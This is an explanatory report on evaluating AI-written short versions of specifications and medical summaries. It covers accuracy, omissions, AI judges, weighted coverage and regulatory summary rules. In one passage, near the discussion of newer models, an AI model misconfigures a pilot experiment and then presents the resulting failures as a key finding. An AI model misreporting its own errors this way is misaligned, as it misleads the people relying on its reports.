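In one trial, weekly doses of 0.75 or 1.5 mg of dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3's description of the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for them left out the doses, the comparison with a placebo and the time limit. A careless summary of a specification can leave out the conditions of a requirement in the same way.

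Only 20% of the 100 medical abstracts contained such a broad conclusion. The share was higher among the summaries, and for most models it rose further when the prompt told them not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Model | Broad conclusions with a simple prompt | Broad conclusions with the accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
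| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Across all the models, the accuracy prompt multiplied the odds of a broad conclusion by 1.9. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracy may have made it more likely, but they didn't test this. Lowering the models' temperature, which controls the randomness of their output, from 0.7 to 0 cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%.

They also compared the models' summaries of the full articles with those that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries.

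The study counted cases where only the tense changed and didn't assess whether the broader conclusions were justified, so many of these cases may be harmless. The models date from early 2025 or before. But a specification's author decides how far a rule extends, so a broader rule is wrong even if it is sensible. The clinic's manager also can't rely on a general request for accuracy. Copying the hard requirements unchanged is safer, and anyone can check the result by searching for the text.

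### Error rates on long documents

Vectara, a company that sells tools for detecting invented content, had models summarise more than 7,700 texts of up to 32,000 tokens. Its own detector found unsupported content in 3.3% of summaries from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, more than 10% from both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 13.6% from Gemini 3 Pro, so stronger reasoning didn't guarantee better accuracy. The models made more errors on longer and more technical texts.

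Another method, FaithJudge, shows an AI judge examples of errors that people have marked in other summaries of the same article. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) reports that this judge agrees with human verdicts notably more than earlier automatic methods do. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) reports error rates by this measure for a selection of models, ranging from 6.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 20.7% for Qwen2.5-72B.

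Some results look far better because they count claims instead of summaries. In *Robust Summarization of Doctor-Patient Conversations* (2026), an AI judge found that only 0.08% of the claims in the best system's notes were invented. If errors are independent and a fraction *e* of claims is wrong, the share of summaries with at least one error among *n* claims is

1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ.

If each summary makes 20 claims, an error rate of 0.08% per claim means that 1.6% of summaries contain at least one error. Even a rate of 1% per claim raises that to 18%.

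There is less evidence on very long documents. *Fast and Faithful* (2026) found that existing benchmarks did not require reasoning over long texts, so it built one from documents of 8,000 to 24,000 tokens and planted errors in half of the answers. Dou and colleagues tested 12 models on 100 legal cases of roughly 32,000 to 512,000 tokens, using summaries by legal experts as the standard.

Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 66.6% of the details in its summaries matching the experts' on a 26-item checklist. Some of the rest may have been true, because details that the experts had left out also counted as mismatches. The model's combined score for precision and recall fell by about 10% between the shortest and longest cases. None of these tests used specifications, so a team that regularly shortens them should measure its own error rate.

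### Testing an AI judge against people

Before relying on an AI judge, someone should compare its verdicts with human ones on a sample, such as 100 requirements from several short versions. The people should label each requirement separately, without seeing the judge's answers.

| | Judge: intact | Judge: damaged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People: intact** | 74 | 6 | 80 |
| **People: damaged** | 8 | 12 | 20 |
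| **Total** | 82 | 18 | 100 |

The judge agrees with the people on 86 of the 100, but much of this could be luck, since both call most requirements intact. Cohen's kappa corrects for that. If their answers were unrelated, the expected agreement would be

*p*ₑ = 0.80 × 0.82 + 0.20 × 0.18 = 0.692.

With an observed agreement *p*ₒ of 0.86,

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ) = (0.86 − 0.692) / (1 − 0.692) = 0.55.

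A kappa of 0 means no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

Kappa can also mislead when damage is rare. Suppose only 5% of the requirements are damaged and the judge performs as before, catching 60% of the damaged ones and wrongly objecting to 7.5% of the intact ones. Raw agreement rises to 91%, but kappa falls to 0.35. Reporting the two underlying rates is clearer, because they show that the judge misses 40% of the damaged requirements, which is far too many if any of them are hard.

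Paschali and colleagues avoided kappa for this reason and used an F1 score, which combines precision and recall. GPT-5 scored 0.55 and 0.56 against two radiologists, who scored 0.53 against each other. GPT-5 therefore agreed with the radiologists about as well as they agreed with each other, although neither level of agreement was very high.

At least two of the three found invented content in 66 (63%) of the 105 summaries they all assessed. In the main test, GPT-5 on its own had found it in at most about 30% of the same model's summaries. The samples differ, but the gap suggests that GPT-5 missed a lot of invented content.

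The human labels can be wrong too. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* warns against treating them as fixed truth and recommends reviewing disputed cases. When the judge and a person disagree about one of the clinic's requirements, someone should reread the original, and the manager can say what she meant.

A second AI judge can catch some of what the first one misses. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) gives GPT-4.1 a list of ten kinds of error, including flipped negations, wrong numbers and omitted qualifiers. It runs the judge twice and rejects a summary if either run finds a fault. If two judges each caught 60% of damaged requirements independently, together they would catch 84%, but wrong objections would rise from 7.5% to 14%.

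Two runs of one model are unlikely to be independent, because they miss the same kinds of error. A model from another company is a better second judge, and also guards against a judge favouring text from its own model family. Paschali and colleagues repeated their evaluation with Google's MedGemma as the judge. Its rankings of the summarisers were consistent with GPT-5's, though it slightly favoured its own summaries.

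The Decoder's *Google DeepMind launches new AI fact-checking benchmark with Gemini in the lead* describes a benchmark that averages the scores of several judges. Averaging is reasonable for ranking models, but for a hard requirement, one judge's objection should be enough to bring in a person. Otherwise, averaging could hide an objection from the only judge that detected the reversal of R4.

### Choosing the judge's questions

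A judge's strictness may depend more on the questions it is given than on which model it is. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) had Claude models grade reports about security problems in invented computer systems. The team had planted the problems, so it knew which reports were correct. A report passed only if the judge answered yes to every question on a checklist.

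A checklist of six questions written by a person passed 96% of the correct reports, while a checklist of twelve written by a model passed 4%. Both rejected every flawed report. The model's checklist was too strict because it included requirements that the task didn't have, such as advice on fixing a problem. Switching between three Claude models changed the pass rates by only a few percentage points.

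Adding questions makes a check wrongly fail more correct reports, even when each question is reasonable. If ten questions each wrongly fail 5% of correct reports, independently of one another, only 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60% of correct reports will pass all ten. On a set of AI-written answers and news summaries that people had labelled, asking for one overall verdict passed 81% of the faithful texts and caught 88% of the unfaithful ones. Asking ten general questions about faithfulness caught 95% of the unfaithful texts but passed only 41% of the faithful ones.

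To find out which questions are responsible for the verdict, Asgari and colleagues use the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a result among its contributors. If the questions are added to the checklist in random order, the text fails at the first one answered "no", and each question answered "no" is equally likely to be that one. So if *k* questions are answered "no", each receives 1/*k* of the responsibility. This share counts as credit if the text was flawed and as blame if it was sound.

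Suppose the clinic's judge uses three questions: does every prohibition still forbid the same things (Q1), are all the numbers and times equivalent (Q2), and does every rule use the manager's exact words (Q3)? People have labelled four short versions.

| Short version | Human label | Questions answered "no" | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverses R4 | Damaged | Q1, Q3 | ½ credit each |
| Changes 48 hours to 24 | Damaged | Q2, Q3 | ½ credit each |
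| Copies R3 exactly, but under the heading "Cancellations" | Damaged | Q1 | 1 credit |
| Changes "48 hours" to "two days" | Sound | Q3 | 1 blame |

Q1 gets 1.5 points of credit, Q2 gets 0.5, and Q3 gets 1 point of credit and 1 of blame. Only Q1 catches the misplaced heading, so it has to stay. Removing Q3 would let the sound version pass, and Q1 or Q2 would still catch every fault that Q3 catches.

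After that, Q2 would be the only question that detects the wrong reminder time, so the judge has to recalculate the shares after each deletion. A question can also score zero just because the sample contains no example of the fault it tests for. Questions about hard requirements should stay on the list regardless of their scores.

In one experiment, asking Claude Opus to improve a checklist made it worse at catching unexpected omissions, which it had learned to catch through revisions based on human labels. Opus removed the open question about whether anything else was missing because it considered the question too vague. After four rounds of review, the checklist caught 25% of those omissions in one run and 8% in another, down from 100%.

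Across 12 series of revisions, the models deleted 186 questions. Of these, 78 had caught a flaw that no other question caught, and only two had contributed to failing a correct report. Human labels were much more useful. After Opus had seen 48 labelled texts, its revised questions passed 71% of the faithful texts in a separate sample, up from 43%, and caught almost as many unfaithful ones as before.

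All the judges and revisers were Claude models, so a judge from another company might have made more difference. The security reports were artificial, although the results on human-labelled texts support the same conclusion. At the clinic, the manager should approve the questions, and anyone who lets a model rewrite them should check the new list against labelled examples.

### Accurate versions that leave out what matters

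Version A contains neither of the manager's prohibitions, but it would still pass Q1, Q2 and Q3. It also scores 5/5 for accuracy, while version C scores 4/5.

A summariser that aims only for accuracy can do better by leaving such rules out, because every extra claim is another chance to make a mistake, and a rule with conditions is harder to restate than a greeting. In tests by Dou and colleagues, 10 of the 12 models scored at least 10 points higher on precision than on recall.

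## Checking that the most important requirements were kept

An accuracy check can't detect an omitted requirement because it only examines sentences in the short version. To test whether the right requirements were kept, the judge has to look for each original requirement in the short version, then combine the results according to the author's priorities.

### Counting how many people chose each point

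Researchers who evaluate summaries often can't ask the author which content matters most. News articles don't label their content by importance, and competent people summarise them differently. The Pyramid method, which Nenkova and Passonneau proposed in 2004, uses those differences. In a later article, *The Pyramid Method*, Nenkova, Passonneau and McKeown accept that summaries with different content can be equally good, and they weight each piece of content by importance by comparing several people's summaries.

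First, several people summarise the same source. An annotator then splits their summaries into content units, each of which is one piece of information, however the writers worded it. A unit's weight is the number of people who included it. Usually a few units appear in every summary and many appear in only one, which gives the pyramid its shape. The score of a new summary is

total weight of its units / highest total weight possible with the same number of units.

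Suppose four receptionists each shorten the clinic's specification to 110 words. All four keep R1 and R2, three keep R5, two keep R8 and two keep R10. R3, R4, R6 and R9 get one vote each. Version A's requirements weigh 4 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 2 = 15, the most that any five can, so it scores 1.00. Version B's weigh 4 + 4 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 11, so it scores 0.73. Most of the receptionists left out the prohibitions, so the method treats them as unimportant.

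The score also depends on the denominator. A version containing only R1 would score 4/4, because no single unit weighs more. A later variant of the method divides by the total weight of the best possible summary of average length. The receptionists kept about five requirements each, so the version with only R1 would score 4/15, or 0.27. This variant makes more sense for a test of omissions because it lowers the score when requirements are missing.

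Other methods also check small pieces of content but choose and weight them differently. Nugget recall comes from contests for question-answering systems. An assessor lists the facts a good answer might contain and marks each as vital or acceptable, and only the vital ones count towards recall. Atomic content units are facts so small that splitting them further wouldn't help the checker, who looks for each one in the new summary. All of them count equally.

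Some recent methods draw up the list from the source itself. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, evaluate AI scribes, programs that draft a doctor's notes from a consultation. Without seeing the note, a model lists the facts established in the conversation. Another step removes weak or duplicate facts and grades the rest for severity. A model then looks for each remaining fact in the note. The team names MED-OMIT, a 2023 method that weights medical facts by importance, as the direct predecessor of this approach.

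Fox and colleagues had good reason not to use clinicians' notes as the standard. They audited 98 of these notes against the transcripts, and every one had at least one material discrepancy. In the larger of the two collections, 56% of the discrepancies were missing facts. The audit was stricter than ordinary medical practice, where a concise note can legitimately leave out some facts. But anyone who tests a new summary against an old one will overlook whatever both omit, so the judge's list should come from the full specification.

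### Using the author's weights

The judge can use the clinic manager's existing ratings of her requirements instead of votes, so nobody has to write extra summaries. More importantly, her ratings measure how much losing a requirement would matter, while votes only count how many writers would include it. R3 got one of the four receptionists' votes, but the manager rated it 9 out of 10. Votes also narrow the differences between requirements. With four writers, the most popular requirement can count at most four times as much as one with a single vote, but the manager rated the reminders (R1) ten times as high as the logo.

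When only one person judges importance, no one else can correct for their blind spots. For example, a manager who never handles complaints may underrate the message logs (R9), and a second opinion from the privacy officer would help.

With *wᵢ* as the weight of requirement *i*, and *kᵢ* equal to 1 if the requirement survives with its meaning intact and 0 if it doesn't,

weighted coverage = Σ *wᵢkᵢ* / Σ *wᵢ*.

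The table includes version C, which matches version B except that it reverses R4.

| | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy** | 5/5 | 5/5 | 4/5 |
| **Plain coverage** | 5/10 | 5/10 | 4/10 |
| **Points kept** | 31 | 43 | 34 |
| **Weighted coverage (of 61)** | 51% | 70% | 56% |
| **Share of the best attainable (44)** | 70% | 98% | 77% |
| **Hard requirements kept** | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |

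Accuracy and plain coverage can't separate A from B, but the manager's weights put B 12 points ahead.

Weighted coverage measures how much of what the manager values is kept, while the share of the best attainable score measures how well the summariser used the space. Even the best selection of whole requirements reaches only 72% weighted coverage at 110 words, so a judge who demanded 90% would be blaming the summariser for the size of the instruction field. If the share is high and weighted coverage is low, the manager needs a larger field rather than a better summariser.

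Two versions with the same score aren't necessarily interchangeable. A version with R1, R3, R4, R5, R9 and R10 also has 43 points, but it doesn't let patients reply to their reminders. The manager may not consider this version and B equally good, in which case her ratings need correcting. She can discover this only if the judge shows her the missing requirements alongside the score.

Counting only omissions can also mislead. *Beyond Omission* (2026) tested three models in English and Bengali, and separated omitted content from content that was incorrect or insufficient, such as a safeguard without its condition. A count of critical omissions showed no difference between the languages, but the two models with downloadable weights did clearly worse on coverage and success in Bengali.

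Partial credit is reasonable when the surviving part is useful by itself. If a short version lets patients confirm and cancel but not rebook, R2 could earn two thirds of its 8 points. A hard requirement should get no partial credit, because a rule that protects diagnoses but not departments would still let the agent text a patient about her oncology appointment.

### Trying other weights

The manager chose her ratings quickly, and she might choose slightly different ones tomorrow. To see whether that matters, the judge can ignore every requirement that A and B treat alike. The gap between them depends on the other six:

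A − B = (*w*₅ + *w*₈ + *w*₁₀) − (*w*₃ + *w*₄ + *w*₉) = 13 − 25 = −12.

Changing one rating can't close this gap on a scale from 1 to 10, because the largest possible change is 8 points, such as raising the greeting (R10) from 2 to 10. Raising the ratings for both the patient's language (R5) and the waiting list (R8) to 10 still leaves B ahead by 43 to 40.

Suppose another manager has a long waiting list and many patients who speak little English. She goes beyond the scale and rates R5 and R8 at 12 each. The total rises to 74 points, and A leads 44 to 43.

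Version A is still unacceptable because it lacks both hard requirements. It is also not a good use of the space under the new ratings. The earlier best selection (R1, R2, R3, R4, R5 and R10) now scores 50 and keeps both prohibitions.

### Why hard requirements need a separate test

In a weighted sum, enough small gains can always make up for one large loss, so giving the two prohibitions very heavy weights may not protect them. The clinic's other eight requirements add up to 43 points, so each prohibition would need a weight of at least 44 to guarantee that a version with both prohibitions beats any version that lacks either.

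The total would then be 131 points, and a version containing only the two prohibitions would score 67%, even though the agent would never remind anyone of an appointment. Losing R1, the reason the clinic wants an agent at all, would remove 8% of the total instead of 16%. The scores would no longer reflect much about how well a version kept the ordinary requirements. With a separate pass-or-fail test, the manager can keep her original weights for everything else.

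Fox and colleagues found evidence that a serious loss can barely change an average score. They removed one fact from each of 131 notes and compared the results with 47 complete notes. Their program checked about 38 facts per note, so one missing fact lowers coverage by less than 3 percentage points. Average coverage was 95.3% for complete notes and 92.9% for notes with an omission.

The team then tried two ways of using the program's verdicts. One flagged a note if its average coverage was too low, and the other if any fact graded critical was missing. With both set to wrongly flag 2.1% of the complete notes, the average caught 7.6% of the omissions and the critical-fact rule caught 20.6%. The team thought of the rule only after seeing these verdicts, so this result may overstate how well it works. It performed similarly on a larger set of notes, catching 24.6% of omissions and wrongly flagging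 2.7% of complete notes.

People who check work for a living seem to reason the same way. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, graded AI models on tasks that staff at the research group Epoch AI do regularly. The best models met 65% of the criteria on average, yet Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of their outputs if an employee had submitted it.

The argument against a separate test is that people mark too many requirements as hard. If the clinic's manager called all ten requirements hard, every 110-word version would fail, and the test wouldn't show that B is better than A. Long lists also produce more false alarms. When Fox and colleagues extended their rule from critical facts to those they graded as supporting, it caught 59.0% of omissions but flagged 35.7% of the complete notes.

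The grades can be unreliable, especially if a model assigns them. When two leading models graded the severity of the same medical details without written criteria, they agreed barely more than chance would predict (a kappa of 0.18). A different pair of models, given written criteria, reached a kappa of 0.66. A physician on the team regraded ten facts that had triggered the rule. Without knowing the model's grades, the physician called only one critical, and six after a second look with more context, but considered all ten clinically material.

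These are good reasons to keep the list short, but they don't justify dropping the privacy rule to keep a greeting and a waiting list. A judge who suspects that the manager has marked too many requirements as hard can still report the weighted scores of the failed versions, so that she can see what she gives up for each hard requirement.

### Whether AI models share people's priorities

A summariser that doesn't know how much weight the manager gives each requirement has to rely on its own sense of what matters. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* gives examples of how far models' choices can be from experts' ratings. When summarising clinical trials in ten words, models still covered the focus of the study and the condition being treated. The study design and statistical significance mostly appeared only in summaries of 100 words or more.

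All three physicians gave significant statistical results the top rating, 5 out of 5, but the space the summaries gave to these results corresponded to a rating of 2.5. For astrophysics papers, the space given to a study's broader context corresponded to 4.6, while the experts' average rating was 2.4, partly because experts already know the context. A summariser with these tendencies might explain what the clinic's agent is for but leave out the rules that limit it.

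A model's ratings of the content matched the experts' view more closely than its summaries did. For GPT-4o, the correlation with the experts' ratings was 0.53 for its own ratings and 0.25 for the content of its summaries. If no author is available, it may therefore help to have the model write down its ratings first and then select content according to them, although the paper didn't test this. A model from another company wouldn't provide a very independent opinion, because models from the same family didn't consistently agree more than models from different families. The paper recommends that users state their priorities explicitly.

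AI scribes also lose important content when they write medical notes in ordinary use. Fox and colleagues cite three published audits in which omissions made up between 54% and 86.3% of all errors, though these figures don't show how many notes had an omission. In the team's own survey of 565 notes from three commercial products, 31.3% contained at least one verified failure of some kind. The largest group of failures was missing or wrongly recorded information about allergies and medication. The result for the patient is the same whatever the cause, but these failures don't prove that the scribes would have rated allergies as unimportant, since a program can also omit or misrecord a fact it would have rated highly.

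Newer models still have this problem. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six recent models met Epoch's standard for employees, and that they struggled to pick out the key findings in research tasks. In the earlier round of tests by Hong and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

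Shortening a list of requirements is less open-ended than research, and the models did better on clearly defined tasks. Giving the summariser the manager's weights makes its task more clearly defined. The judge still has to check the result, because the summariser may not follow the weights.

### Why AI judges overlook missing text

If an AI model does the checking, it may fail to notice that something is missing. Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AbsenceBench* by removing roughly a tenth of the lines from poems, lists of numbers and records of code changes. They gave 14 models both the original and the edited text and asked them to list the missing lines.

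The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had an average F1 score of 71.2%. No model scored above 40.0% on the code changes. The team also ran a reversed version of the test on three of the models, which had to find inserted lines instead of missing ones. All three scored around 99.5% on poems and at least 86.2% on code. Their scores were on average 56.9% lower when they had to find missing lines.

Models did worse when fewer lines were missing. A judge may therefore be more likely to overlook the one rule missing from a lightly edited specification than a rule missing from a drastically cut one.

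Fu and colleagues suspect that the cause is attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each part of a text to other parts. A model can attend to an inserted line but not to a deleted one. To test this, they put a marker reading "missing line" wherever they had removed a line. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose from 66.9% to 83.3%, and the two other models they tried also improved. This is consistent with their explanation but doesn't prove it, because a marker would make the task easier for almost any reader.

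A simple program can solve these tasks perfectly by comparing the two texts line by line. But this won't work when requirements are reworded, a situation Fox and colleagues studied in medical notes.

Researchers tried eight ways of asking a GPT model to judge a note. For each, they compared its verdict on a flawed note with its verdict on the same note without the flaw. Guessing would favour the sound note 50% of the time. Counting ties as half, the model favoured the sound note in 79% to 94% of pairs when the flaw was an added or altered statement, and in 50% to 63% when it was an omission.

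In practice, a judge sees only one note and has no perfect copy for comparison. Two of the eight designs asked for a yes-or-no verdict on whether the note was both accurate and complete. They flagged 40% to 42% of the notes with an omission, but also 32% of the complete ones. The team reworded the question, asked it eight times and had a program search for a better prompt, but none of this made the judge usable. A Gemini model detected somewhat more omissions but showed the same gap between omissions and other errors.

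The models in *AbsenceBench* are old, and most of the judges in the medical study had no room to reason before answering. A large reasoning budget raised the plain prompt's score on omissions from 57% to 67% of pairs, so stronger reasoning helps. But evidence from other tasks suggests the weakness persists. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) had models review lists of acceptable answers. When two answers were missing, models with 7 to 14 billion parameters found them only 10% to 15% of the time, yet they added about one wrong answer to each complete list. More capable models added answers more readily but were no better at finding the missing ones.

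*MissingBench-Verified* (2026) tested nine more recent models on photographs from which someone had removed an essential part of an object. When asked directly about that part, the models correctly said it wasn't visible in 39.6% to 70.1% of cases, compared with 97.6% for people. The nine included Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol but not the strongest models of late 2026. Pictures differ from text, and a model may expect a bicycle to have pedals more strongly than it expects a clinic to have a rule about cancellations. Even so, asking directly evidently doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

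### Asking about each requirement

The most effective change in the medical study was to replace the question about whether anything was missing with a separate question about each fact on a list. On one set of notes, this raised the score on omissions from 57% to 79% of pairs. When the model received such a list but still gave one overall score, it reached only 63%, so most of the improvement came from the separate verdicts.

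A judge should therefore answer a separate question about each requirement and never rely on "Is anything missing?" At the clinic, the AI judge should get ten questions, each with the full text of one requirement. For R4, it could start by quoting the sentence in the short version that tells the agent when it may cancel an appointment. If there is no such sentence, R4 is missing. If there is one, the judge has to decide whether an agent could obey it and still cancel without the patient's explicit confirmation. A program can check that the quotation appears in the short version and calculate the overall score, so the model doesn't have to.

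This conflicts somewhat with the experiment by Asgari and colleagues, in which an open question about anything else missing caught omissions that a checklist hadn't foreseen. Their checklist covered the faults that someone expected in a report. The clinic's list contains every requirement in the specification, so any omission should match an entry, provided someone has checked the list against the full text. The judge can still be asked an open question at the end as a precaution. If the answer names a missing rule, the judge should look into it, but a "no" is only weak evidence that nothing is missing.

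With separate questions, Fox and colleagues' rule about critical facts caught only 39.7% of the critical omissions in their full set. A single long prompt that told the model to list the facts and then check each one caught 58.9%. It cost about $0.05 per note, roughly a tenth of the price of the separate questions, but it wrongly flagged 6.2% of the complete notes, compared with 2.7% for the separate questions, and didn't name the missing fact. For a hard requirement, the separate questions are worth the higher price because the manager needs to know what to restore.

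Both methods had to identify the important facts from a conversation, whereas the clinic's judge already has the manager's list. That should make the task easier, though the study doesn't show by how much. Even with a perfect list, the judge could still miss an omission when related text remains. When a second mention of the missing fact survived elsewhere in the note, the long prompt caught 7% of the omissions and the rule caught none. A short version of the clinic's specification might drop R4 but keep a sentence such as "Thank patients who confirm a cancellation." A judge looking for R4 could accept this as evidence that R4 is still there, although the sentence doesn't forbid the agent to cancel when a patient says nothing. The judge should count R4 as kept only if the sentence it quotes would stop the agent from doing so.

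People need the list too. In a study of AI-drafted messages to patients, cited by Fox and colleagues, physicians caught only a quarter to a third of omissions and about the same share of other errors. A manager who reads version A from start to finish may find nothing wrong with it. If she goes through her ten requirements and marks where each one appears, she will see that R3 and R4 are missing.

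## Checking that the short version says what it leaves out

Suppose the clinic makes two copies of version B. Both contain the same five requirements in the same words, but one ends with a note that lists the missing subjects and points to the manager's full specification. The copies have equal accuracy and weighted coverage, so the tests in the two preceding sections give them the same results.

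A short copy that lists the subjects it leaves out can lead to different results from one that doesn't. If a patient answers her reminder in Polish, a nurse using the copy without the list finds no rule about languages, so she may reasonably conclude that the clinic doesn't have one and reply in English. A nurse with the other copy sees "language" among the missing subjects and looks up R5. The copy without the list can also mislead whoever revises it next year, because they may take it for the whole specification.

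*COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026) points out that an omitted fact leaves nothing in the summary to check, so whoever shortened the specification has to say what was left out.

### What a note costs

A list of omissions uses some of the space that the shortening was meant to save. Version B has 105 words, and the agent's instruction field holds 110. Adding the nine-word note "Omitted (see original): language, report, logo, waiting list, greeting" would bring the total to 114, four words over the limit.

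The manager could tighten the wording of the five requirements by four words. She could also replace the message logs (R9) with the patient's language (R5), which is five words shorter. The requirements would then take 100 words, and the note, which would mention the logs instead of the language, would still take nine. This version scores 42 points, against 43 for version B and 44 for the best selection without a note. Including the note therefore lowers the score by one or two points. The manager may not want to give up the logs, though.

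Listing the omitted requirements by number takes even fewer words. "Omitted: R5–R8, R10. See original." fits in the five words that version B has left. But "R5" means nothing to a nurse who has never seen the full specification, so she has no reason to look it up when a patient writes in Polish. And if the agent can't open the specification, "For anything else, ask reception" would use those five words better.

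The length of a note listing omissions matters less in longer documents. If a team halves a 12,800-word specification, a note that names twenty omitted subjects in three words each takes up less than 1% of the result.

That holds only if the note names the subjects left out instead of repeating what the summariser cut. *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested a program that flags every sentence of a medical source that seems both important and missing from the summary. The program was set to miss at most 15% of the true omissions, on average. It flagged 26% and 29% of the source sentences in radiology reports and consultation transcripts, respectively. For three kinds of longer document, it flagged between 62% and 72%, so much that a reader might as well read the original.

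### The Highlights of a US drug label

Prescription drugs in the United States come with detailed prescribing information. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves the text, which is meant for health professionals, according to FDA's *Requirements on content and format of labeling* (2006). The text begins with a short version called Highlights, which the Code of Federal Regulations (2017) limits to half a sheet of letter paper, in two columns of 8-point type.

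The rule also specifies what Highlights must contain, including the drug's uses, doses, contraindications (situations in which a patient should not take it), warnings, side effects and interactions, and the date of the last revision. Highlights must also carry a standard statement that it lacks some of the information needed to use the drug safely and effectively, with a reference to the full text. For a drug with a one-word name, the statement is 21 words long.

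Every label has the same statement, so a doctor can't learn from it what a particular label's Highlights leave out. Other parts of the rule are more informative. A table of contents lists the numbered sections of the full text, including subjects that have no heading in Highlights, such as overdose and clinical studies. Any reference from Highlights to the full text must give the section number. The list of common side effects must state the criterion for including them, such as how often they occur, so a doctor can tell that rarer ones may be missing.

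If the FDA requires a boxed warning, usually about a risk of death or serious injury, Highlights must summarise it in at most 20 lines, which don't count towards the half page. A sentence beside the summary refers the doctor to the complete warning. The clinic could similarly give R3 and R4 their own field, outside the 110 words.

### The summary of an EU prospectus

A company that wants to sell shares to the public in the European Union usually has to publish a prospectus, which describes the business, the shares and the risks. *Regulation (EU) 2017/1129* (2017), as amended up to June 2026, limits a share prospectus to 300 sides of A4 paper. It normally limits the summary, which doesn't count towards that total, to seven.

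The summary has four sections in a fixed order: an introduction with warnings, then key information on the company, on the securities and on the offer. It may list no more than 15 risk factors. The warnings must tell investors to treat the summary as an introduction to the prospectus and to base any decision on the whole document.

Article 11 covers what happens if the summary is bad. Nobody is liable on the basis of the summary alone unless it meets one of two conditions:

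- it is misleading, inaccurate or inconsistent when read together with the rest of the prospectus
- it does not provide, when read together with the rest, key information to help investors decide

The first condition is close to a test of accuracy, and the second is close to a test of selection. A summary must pass both, so a company can't make up for omitting a risk by describing everything else correctly. By the same standard, version C of the clinic's specification fails because it reverses R4, and version A fails because it omits both prohibitions. Version B passes if the manager agrees that its five requirements are the key ones.

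Adding a note about omissions would not make version A acceptable. Every prospectus summary must include a warning to read the rest, yet the people responsible for the summary can still be liable if it leaves out key information. The clinic's manager should be equally strict about a short version that omits the privacy rule, even if a note discloses the omission.

The words "when read together" are harder to apply. They let a court use the full prospectus to show what is wrong with the summary. But a company might argue that the full text supplies whatever the summary lacks, which would leave the second condition with little effect. A judge at the clinic should use the full specification only to find gaps in the short version, because the nurse or the agent may have only the short version.

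The American rules also require Highlights to give section numbers, while the European rules forbid a prospectus summary to refer readers to the rest of the prospectus. The European ban prevents a company from replacing the description of an awkward risk with a page number. For the same reason, "For privacy, see R3" is no substitute for stating R3. If the manager has agreed to drop a requirement, however, a pointer to it is better than no mention.

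### Whether readers notice

A legal requirement to print a notice doesn't show that anyone reads it. In an experiment on search results reported in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), some participants answered wrongly when asked whether the page had included an AI summary, and the paper suggests that the label's small type may be one reason. Readers may also not follow pointers. *First Impressions* (2026) cites research in which people who saw an AI summary were less likely to click on the links that followed.

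Neither finding concerns a list of omissions, though the study by Bedi and colleagues comes closer. Three clinicians carried out 75 reviews of medical summaries, and did about half of the reviews with the program's flags. They highlighted important missing content and then edited the summary.

| | Without flags | With flags |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions the clinicians highlighted themselves | 50.4% | 60.3% |
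| Omissions either highlighted or flagged | 50.4% | 79.0% |
| Minutes per review | 11.4 | 11.3 |

The higher figure, 79.0%, counts every omission that the program flagged correctly, even if the clinician ignored the flag. The increase in what the clinicians highlighted themselves could be due to chance (p = 0.08), and they highlighted only about half of the sentences that the program had flagged as omissions. In an automatic check of the edited summaries, omissions had also fallen by similar amounts with and without the flags. The study had only three clinicians, so it isn't conclusive, but a judge shouldn't assume that readers will act on a note just because it is there.

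The note may help an AI reader more if it appears where the agent will need the missing rule. The markers that Fu and colleagues put in place of missing lines helped models find the gaps. That doesn't show that a model would look up a missing rule unprompted, but it suggests putting "Languages: see R5" next to the rule about replies instead of at the end.

### Marking lost information automatically

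Researchers have tried to generate such notes automatically. *InfoLossQA* (Trienes, Joseph and colleagues, 2024) had annotators compare 104 abstracts of medical trials with plain-language versions by GPT-4. For each loss of information that might matter to a patient, an annotator wrote a question that a reader of the plain version could ask, then answered it from the original. In one case, the original reported that an exercise improved the function of an artery in the arm, but the plain version mentioned only "arm function". The annotator asked how the researchers had measured the effect, and answered that they measured how far the artery widened.

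Of the 1,000 questions, 25.9% concerned information that GPT-4 had deleted. The other 74.1% concerned information it had kept but made too vague, which a list of dropped requirements would not include. The proportions would probably differ for a specification cut in half, because the plain versions were nearly as long as the originals, averaging 271 tokens compared with 312.

Models at the time were poor at finding the losses. GPT-4's questions at least partly covered 31.5% of the annotators' questions, and the best method covered 42.9%. The team didn't test whether the questions and answers helped patients understand the trials.

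A more recent program learns from doctors' past choices to predict which sentences of a patient's notes a doctor would carry over into a summary. Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026), in *OmitEHR*, trained and tested the prediction model on 5,000 hospital admissions. For each new AI-written summary, the program takes the 100 sentences with the highest predicted chance and has a language model check which are missing. This takes less than 20 seconds and costs between $0.03 and $0.13.

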